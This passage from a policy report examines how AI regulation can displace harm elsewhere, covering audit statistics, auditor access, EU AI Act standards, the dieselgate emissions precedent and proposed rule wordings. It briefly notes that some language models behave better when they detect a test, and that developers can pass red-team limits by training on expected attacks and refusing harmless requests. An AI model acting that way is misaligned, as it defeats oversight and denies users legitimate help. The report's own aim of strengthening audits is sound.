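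The increase is easier to detect in the combined count for all the sites, because random rises on some sites partly cancel random falls on others, while the displaced posts all add to the total. If the sites' counts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √100 × 20 = 200. The 400 extra posts then put the total two standard deviations above its normal level of 10,000, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. The table shows how the result depends on the auditor's information and on whether the sites vary together.

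| Situation | Standard deviation | Size of the increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sites vary independently and the normal total is known | 200 | 2.0 |
| Sites vary independently and the auditor has one earlier month to compare | 283 | 1.4 |
| Sites have a correlation of 0.05 and the normal total is known | 488 | 0.8 |

The second row is worse because the earlier month also contains random variation. A longer record from before the rule would largely solve this. In the third row, the sites tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because the same news stories affect them all, so the variation no longer cancels out. Even a correlation of 0.05 hides the increase. Control sites that respond to the same news can help, because the auditor can subtract their change.

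The Bogotá study faced both difficulties. The about 900 extra crimes would amount to about one for every 87 of the 77,848 nearby streets the researchers monitored. Treated streets were also close together, so neighboring streets tended to be exposed to displacement as a group. Standard methods would therefore have made the results look more precise than they were.

Blattman and colleagues used randomization inference instead. A computer repeatedly reassigns the treatment using the real experiment's random procedure, and researchers check how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one they observed. An AI company could allow this test by introducing a new filter in randomly chosen communities first. The test would not work if the company chose the communities that already had the most complaints.

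If the auditor raises an alarm at two standard deviations, or 400 posts, the audit will miss a displacement of exactly 400 posts about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. Displacement would have to reach around 560 posts for the audit to catch it about 80% of the time. If the large platform had removed 1,000 posts, that would be a displacement rate of 56%. An audit that finds nothing should report this figure, so that readers don't take the result as strong evidence that no harm moved.

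*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalyzed a policing experiment and concluded that large displacement within a kilometer was unlikely, but it could not rule out a small amount. An earlier paper, *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, argued that conventional studies are often poor at finding displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. An AI audit would repeat that mistake if it ran thousands of tests on the target but only 50 on each buffer (an area where the harm might have moved).

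### What an auditor needs to see

Most audits examine a system as it is now, but a displacement audit also requires either the old version of the model, to run new tests on, or detailed records of how that version behaved. For an erasure request, this means measuring how exposed similar records are before the developer deletes anything.

The auditor also needs the cases the official metric leaves out, such as user reports that a platform did not count or applicants whose race is unknown. For example, an auditor who knew how many applicants of unknown race a tool selected could narrow the bounds on its impact ratio without learning anyone's race.

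People disagree more about how much access auditors should have to the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and examine its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, including training data, documents and internal test results.

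Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests often miss unusual failures, because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Such tests also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks harmful answers, the model underneath may be as dangerous as before, which matters if the company also sells the model without the filter. A developer that knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. As of January 2024, outside audits of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access.

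Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It is relatively cheap, reveals few secrets and still works when a company changes its technology. It also produces evidence of how the system behaves in use, which documents and code may not reflect. They considered black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. They agreed that it is sometimes not enough, but thought that access to the whole development process was often unnecessary.

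The best kind of access for detecting displacement depends on where the harm might have moved. Black-box access to the old and new versions of a model is enough to tell whether the new one refuses more harmless questions. White-box access is more useful after unlearning, because auditors can train the model further, which can reveal information it no longer gives when asked. Neither kind of access shows whether users have switched to a different kind of attack or whether an employer has stopped using a tool. To find that out, auditors need outside-the-box information about real use, and sometimes records from another company.

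Auditors can run their own tests or check evidence that the company has gathered. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls the first method direct assessment and the second indirect verification. Lam and colleagues, who worked at an audit firm, based their own procedure on indirect verification because they thought it was more efficient at large companies and kept auditors from having to judge their own testing. But they acknowledged that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Direct assessment is also the safer choice for finding harm that has moved, since a company's evidence usually comes from the places it was told to check.

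Auditors' access in 2026 still depends on the particular law or agreement. The outside reviewer of Meta's housing ads saw only totals for each ad, while AISI's December report covered both what models did and what they wrote as they reasoned. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to platforms' data and systems. Cen and Alur note that this lets researchers look for problems that regulators may not have considered, so it is the most promising of these arrangements for choosing new buffers.

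### Unannounced tests

If a company knows when an audit will happen, it can behave well only during the audit. In the simulations of repeated audits, a secret schedule removed this option. An auditor can likewise keep secret which languages, job categories or types of post the next test will cover.

The roadblocks in Fortaleza are some evidence that surprise helps in practice. Police commanders varied the places and times so that drivers could not predict them. Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement to blocks within 1.5 kilometers and suggested that the drivers' uncertainty might be crucial. Their study did not compare surprise roadblocks with predictable ones, so it cannot show how much the surprise contributed. By contrast, in an experiment in India described by Blattman and colleagues, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes.

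Unannounced tests work best when they look like ordinary use. An auditor could open normal accounts, spread the tests over several weeks and write requests as real users do. Black-box access suits these tests because a company that has to prepare a secure room for auditors knows they are coming.

An auditor can choose buffers in advance and keep them secret by giving a dated plan to the regulator and publishing it after the tests. If the plan were published earlier, the company would know where to behave well. Companies would still know the rules and the general method. Lam and colleagues consider public criteria essential for interpreting an audit, and an auditor can publish those without revealing the individual questions or dates.

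### Cost, privacy, trade secrets and false alarms

Testing several buffers costs more than checking one metric. The COPS Office advises police not to look for displacement if crime in the target has not fallen, and an auditor could usually check the target first too. The auditor would still need to test the buffers if a rule may have done damage without achieving anything, such as safety training that raises refusals but stops no attacks. Useful tests can be cheap, as the experiment on Meta's housing ads showed. Following harmful posts across 100 sites every month would cost far more, and a regulator might reasonably do it only for serious harms.

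Privacy is a harder objection, because finding displaced harm can mean collecting data on people the rule did not cover. An auditor may need the race of applicants who declined to give it, or the browsing histories of people who left a platform. For some questions, data from volunteers is enough, as in the study of age checks that used browsing records. For others, a company can run the auditor's calculation and release only totals, combining small groups so that nobody can identify individuals. The auditor then has to trust the company's calculation or check a sample of it. Auditors should not have access to some places, such as private messages, and an honest auditor would list these as unmeasured instead of assuming that no harm moved there.

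Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe a way for auditors to run any test they like on a model without being able to copy it. Auditors could also work in secure rooms and accept legal penalties for leaks, as they do in other industries. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Many displacement tests don't need them, because counting refusals in Swahili or rejected applicants of unknown race doesn't require access to a model's weights.

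Finally, an auditor who looks in more places will raise more false alarms. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, with a starting presumption and a chosen false-positive rate, much as a court presumes innocence and requires a standard of proof. If the auditor tests 20 buffers, setting the rate at 0.25% for each instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but the audit will miss more real displacement. A two-stage audit is a reasonable compromise. The auditor uses a lenient threshold to choose which buffers to test again, then collects new data and applies a strict threshold before accusing anyone.

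## How standards can be written to resist displacement

Auditors who find that harm has moved can do little if the rule does not cover where it went. Much of that coverage depends on technical standards, because AI laws often state a general duty and leave the details to a committee.

### Who writes the technical requirements

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make their systems accurate and secure. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out how providers could do this in practice, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21.

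The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a harmonised standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but must then show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

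The international bodies ISO and IEC also write AI standards. By July 2026 their joint committee had published 44 and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for companies. It describes how to find, measure and manage risks but does not set the level of risk a company may accept.

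According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The Joint Research Centre says the main difference is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization that uses AI, while the AI Act protects individuals. Suppose a vendor of hiring software rewrites its contracts so that its customers pay for any discrimination claim. The vendor's risk falls, but applicants are no safer. Under a standard concerned with risks to the vendor, this could count as an improvement.

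### What the European texts contain

The table shows where five of JTC 21's standards stood in late 2026. The first became a harmonised standard in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The publication dates for the cybersecurity and logging drafts are planned dates from CEN-CENELEC's catalog entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

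| Subject | Status | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In the Official Journal since October 14, 2026 | A process for running and documenting development |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | A process in which the provider decides what risk is acceptable |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft sent out in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | Criteria for judging whether a safeguard achieves its goal |
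| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Draft sent out in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 | Requirements for recording what a system does |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Draft dated November 2026 | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias |

These standards are late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because of "the delayed preparation of standards". Standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI built into products that already need outside safety checks has until August 2028.

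The quality management standard reached the Official Journal about three months after adoption. At that pace, the logging standard would gain legal force around the end of August 2027, leaving providers about three months before the first deadline.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have let AI standards skip the final vote if an earlier consultation ends in approval. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the standard's next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). So even if an expert points out that a requirement can be met by moving harm, the committee might publish it unchanged. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development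 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A standard can require an outcome (such as fewer people harmed), a process (such as assessing risks and recording the results), or a number (such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8). The European texts mostly require processes. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Joint Research Centre thought standards might not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every kind of system. It wanted standards to require providers to show that the thresholds they chose were appropriate.

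Without a shared numerical threshold, providers have no official limit that they can meet by moving harm elsewhere. But a provider that chooses its own measures can choose ones that miss the harm it has moved, and two providers can both comply while accepting very different risks. An assessor can still ask about displacement because the draft covers foreseeable misuse, the overall risk that remains after safeguards, and information gathered after the product goes on sale.

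The bias draft raises a similar concern. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, the draft covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final requirements depend heavily on that specification, a provider could avoid testing for bias against a group by leaving the group out of the specification.

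### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

The EU's car emissions limits show what can happen when regulators widen a test that firms have learned to pass. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that damage health. Between 2001 and 2015, the EU lowered the NOx limit for new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometer to 80. Testers checked compliance by running each new model through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory.

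In September 2015, US authorities accused Volkswagen of breaking emissions rules. The company admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained a device that turned the emissions controls on only when it detected a laboratory test. Some language models similarly behave better when they detect a test. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that most diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, so Volkswagen's device was only part of the problem. Before the scandal, nobody had systematically compared manufacturers' real emissions in Europe, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation's *Road tested*.

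Carbon dioxide figures for new cars allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate. The EU introduced mandatory limits on these emissions in 2009. From then until 2016, average emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometer in the laboratory, from 146 to 118, but by only an estimated 7 grams on the road, from 172 to 165. The gap between the two, which the official test did not count, grew by 21 grams, from 26 to 47. If the limits caused all of these changes, the displacement rate is 21/28, or 75%.

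The EU responded to the NOx problem by adding a test on public roads, with portable instruments attached to the car. New models have had to pass it since September 2017. A conformity factor sets how far a car's emissions on the road may exceed the laboratory limit.

| Emissions standard | Conformity factor | On-road NOx limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
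| Euro 6d, from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, from 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) justified the margin by citing the uncertainty of portable instruments and manufacturers' need for time to adapt. The European Court of Auditors thought emissions would have fallen further under the temporary limit first proposed, 128 mg/km. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission had to propose putting the margins back into law after a court judgment in December 2018.

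The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 petrol and diesel cars. Most of the diesels approved before approval required an on-road test emitted up to several grams of NOx per kilometer, although their laboratory limits were 0.18 or 0.08 grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new requirement met their on-road limits.

The centre tested those cars under the conditions that manufacturers had prepared for, so roadside measurements of passing cars are better evidence of emissions in ordinary traffic. Using measurements from 2013 to 2023, researchers at TU Dresden (2025) found that the on-road test had brought diesel NOx into line with the requirements. Before that, new generations of diesel cars had often emitted more NOx on the road than older ones, even as the limits tightened.

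The on-road test still leaves gaps because it applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. Without these ranges, a tester could make almost any car fail by driving it in an extreme way. But the auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to the permitted conditions and leave emissions high outside them. The campaign group Transport & Environment reported in *EU air quality rules are failing, says Court of Auditors* that a new diesel approved under the test could still emit nine times the limit. The truck tests had a similar gap. DieselNet's *ICCT study analyzes real world NOx performance of Euro VI-D trucks* (2021) describes a study of seven trucks. All met their limits, but urban driving, which the official tests did not cover adequately, produced 50% to 90% of their NOx.

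### Rewriting four clauses

Regulators could widen AI tests in a similar way. The simple and revised wordings below are this report's own illustrations. No legislature or standards body has adopted the revised versions, and nobody has tested them.

Some of the safeguards in the revised clauses come from existing research and rules. Imana and colleagues recommended counting the people an ad reaches and protecting its total impressions, and China's standard pairs two refusal limits. The EU's emissions regulation required the Commission to review the final margin every year. Each revised clause would need a similar review date.

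### Erasure

A simple clause could rely on the usual test of unlearning:

> A membership inference attack must flag an erased record no more often than a record the developer never used.

A developer can pass by deleting the record and retraining the model, even if the privacy onion effect then exposes people with similar data.

> The developer must delete the record, retrain the model without it, and log the data used in each training run. Every quarter, it must count how many of the remaining people the attack identifies, and separately count those whose data most resembles the deleted records. If either count rises by more than half, the developer must strengthen privacy protection before releasing another version.

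This clause uses a count of people because an average over all records could hide the change. In the onion experiment, the number of remaining images that the attack found rose from about 45 to 270, so the clause would require the developer to act. A stricter limit, such as 10%, would often raise false alarms, because a count of 45 can easily change by that much by chance. The log is needed because tests of a finished model cannot prove erasure.

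Repeating the attack every quarter would be expensive, so the developer of a large language model would have to use a weaker test. Stronger protection would also make the model less accurate. The developer could not avoid these problems by refusing erasure requests, because each person's right to erasure does not depend on what happens to others.

### Content removal

The Take It Down Act suggests a simple clause for intimate images:

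> A platform must remove at least 95% of validly reported images within 48 hours.

A platform can improve this percentage by making its reporting form hard to use, so that fewer victims complete a valid report. It can also delete whatever anyone reports, lawful or not, and ignore altered copies.

The percentage also gives every image the same weight. Suppose a platform removes 99 images on time and leaves up one that 100,000 people see after the deadline. Its score is 99%, but the average number of late viewers is 1,000 per reported image.

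> Within 48 hours of a report through any channel, a platform must remove the image and any altered copies on its service. On average, no more than ten people per reported image may see it or a copy after the deadline. The platform must publish how many reports it rejected. An independent reviewer must check a random sample of removals, and no more than 5% may be mistaken.

A limit on the share of viewers who see an image after it is reported would be a poor substitute, because a platform could meet it more easily if more people saw the image before anyone reported it. Treating altered copies as one item follows the same logic as giving every version of a post the highest score in its group. An auditor could plant altered copies of harmless images to test whether the platform's search finds them.

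The reviewer would need about 460 removals to estimate a mistake rate near 5% to within two percentage points, and a small platform might not have that many. Searching for copies also requires storing a digital fingerprint of each intimate image, and the search will sometimes flag a lawful picture.

Even this clause would not stop someone from making a new image with an AI tool. The 2026 changes to the AI Act ban AI systems that generate nonconsensual intimate material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban applies to the tool, wherever people post the results.

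### Hiring

The simplest hiring clause turns the four-fifths rule into a requirement:

> Every group's impact ratio must be at least 0.8.

Suppose a hiring standard requires the selection rate for women to be at least four-fifths of the rate for men. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women can pass by selecting 13 fewer men, or by changing its advertising so that 25 of the women it would have rejected never apply.

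Forbidding any group's selection rate to fall would stop the employer from cutting men's jobs, but it would also stop some real improvements. If there are exactly 80 jobs, women can gain only if men lose. Selecting 44 men and 36 women would give a ratio of about 0.82, with six jobs moving from men to women. A ban on losses is better suited to loans, where a lender can approve more women without approving fewer men. For a fixed number of jobs, the clause could protect the total instead:

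> Every group's impact ratio must be at least 0.8 at the cutoff the employer actually uses. The employer must not meet this requirement by filling fewer jobs. It must publish how many people in each group applied and how many it selected, and the same figures for applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

The employer that selected 13 fewer men would now break the rule. The published figures would show that the number of women applying fell from 100 to 75. That would not prove that the employer had discouraged women from applying, but it would give an investigator a reason to ask.

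US law prohibits employers from using different cutoffs for different races or sexes, so the employer would need better selection criteria, which take time to develop and may not exist. The employer could also pass or fail by luck when a group is small, because one more hire from a group of ten applicants changes its selection rate by ten percentage points. Combining several years of data would help. Guha and colleagues object that a strict ratio can resemble a quota, and this objection applies to both wordings.

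### Red-team thresholds

A regulator that wanted safer language models might write:

> No more than 5% of the attacks in the official test may succeed.

A developer can pass by training its model on the expected attacks and making it refuse more of everything, including harmless questions.

> No more than 5% of attacks may succeed in any supported language, whether in single questions or long conversations. The model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests in any language or subject. The assessor must keep the test questions secret, replace them at least once a year, and list the kinds of attack it did not test.

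The limits now apply to each combination of language and subject, so good results in English cannot offset bad ones in Swahili. But ten languages and ten subjects make 100 combinations, and testing each with 300 harmless questions would take 30,000 questions.

With so many separate limits, good models would also fail by chance. A model that refuses 3% of harmless requests in every combination has about a 2% chance of exceeding 5% in any one sample of 300, but about an 87% chance of doing so at least once across 100 independent samples. If the assessor repeated each failed test with new questions and counted only a second failure, that 87% would drop to about 4%. But retesting would also raise the chance that a model refusing 7% of harmless requests in a particular subject would pass that subject, from about 10% to about 19%.

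### Who answers for harm that moves

A standard could cover every product that a firm and its subsidiaries offer. It is reasonable to hold the firm responsible for harm that moves from one of its products to another, because it controls them and has records of how people use them. For example, the owner of an image tool like Grok can count the images people make on its social network and in its separate app. The same approach would make it harder for a developer to avoid a computing threshold by splitting one model into several.

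Responsibility is harder to assign when harm moves to another firm. If US states had held Pornhub responsible for viewing that moved to sites without age checks, they would have punished a compliant company for its competitors' violations. Pornhub also had no access to its competitors' records. The European draft on risk management has a similar limit, since it defines post-market monitoring as reviewing experience with the systems a provider itself sells. A provider could do this well and never learn that its former users had switched to a more dangerous rival.

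If a vendor withdraws a hiring tool from a regulated market but licenses it to a partner that sells it there, the vendor should share responsibility with the partner. The vendor chose to move the risk, and it profits from the arrangement.

To detect other movement between firms, the regulator has to watch the whole market. It could pay for a panel of volunteers who share their browsing records, like the one that revealed what happened after the age-check laws. Guha and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harmful behavior by AI. A government agency would pass each incident to the responsible authority, or identify a gap if there was none. Incidents in such gaps could be early signs that harm had moved. They also suggested a simple register of models to help regulators work out which other models might share a reported problem.

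Outside researchers can do some of this monitoring. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU allowed independent groups to carry out emissions tests, although the European Court of Auditors warned that the high cost might limit them. Hartmann and colleagues found that the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, does not give outside researchers access to data. They called for researchers to have access to the data and models of at least the high-risk systems.

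A national regulator often has little power over foreign companies, as US states found when they tried to enforce age checks. It can still measure how many residents use a foreign service and send that evidence to authorities in the company's home country.

### Vagueness, cost and gaming

A general duty not to displace harm would be too vague to enforce. A firm would not know where to look, and a regulator could accuse it of missing almost anything. The Joint Research Centre warned that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were "overly abstract or open". The revised clauses are more specific, but people would still disagree about which records are similar or which copies are altered versions of the same image. Published examples would settle some of these disputes.

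The cost of broader tests is a more serious objection. A €200,000 test would take 2% of revenue at a firm that earns €10 million a year and 0.002% at one that earns €10 billion. Guha and colleagues warned that licensing could disproportionately burden developers with fewer resources and help a few rich companies dominate the market, and that many of the same concerns apply to audits. Exempting small firms would protect them but make them an obvious place for others to move harm. A regulator could instead pay for shared tests and run them on a sample of small firms each year.

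Large firms can also more easily afford to send experts to the committees that write standards. The Commission's original request for AI standards called for measures to help small businesses and civil society take part. In October 2026, the Commission proposed changes to the wider standards system that would increase participation by smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

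Firms will probably find ways to game the revised clauses too. A developer could argue for a narrow definition of a harmless question, and a platform could search less thoroughly for altered copies. But diesel car testing suggests that a wider test can still reduce harm. Manufacturers could tune cars to the new conditions, yet NOx emissions on ordinary roads fell because the test now covered much more of the driving people actually do.

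### When a narrow metric is better

A narrow metric is easy to calculate, and courts and the public can check it. An impact ratio, for example, requires only four numbers. Firms also know in advance what they have to do, which makes it harder for a regulator to treat them unfairly.

A narrow rule can also start sooner. Suppose a narrow rule cuts measured harm by 50 units a year with a displacement rate of 40%, so the net reduction is 30 units. A broader rule would achieve a net reduction of 45 units a year but take two years longer to write, which is realistic given the delays to the AI Act's standards. The broader rule would catch up six years after the narrow rule started, when each would have prevented 180 units of harm. AI may change so much in six years that both rules are obsolete.

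The narrow rule is therefore often the better one to start with, especially if harm has few places to go or moving it is expensive. The regulator should measure harm in the places it is likely to move to from the beginning, and commit to widening the rule on a fixed date if harm has moved there. Without a fixed date, widening the rule can take years. The Joint Research Centre pointed out the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, but binding on-road limits did not begin until 2017.

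The Commission's proposal of October 2026 aims to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, which is still slow for AI. A standard could keep its general duties in the main text and put its limits and test questions in an annex that a small committee can change quickly.
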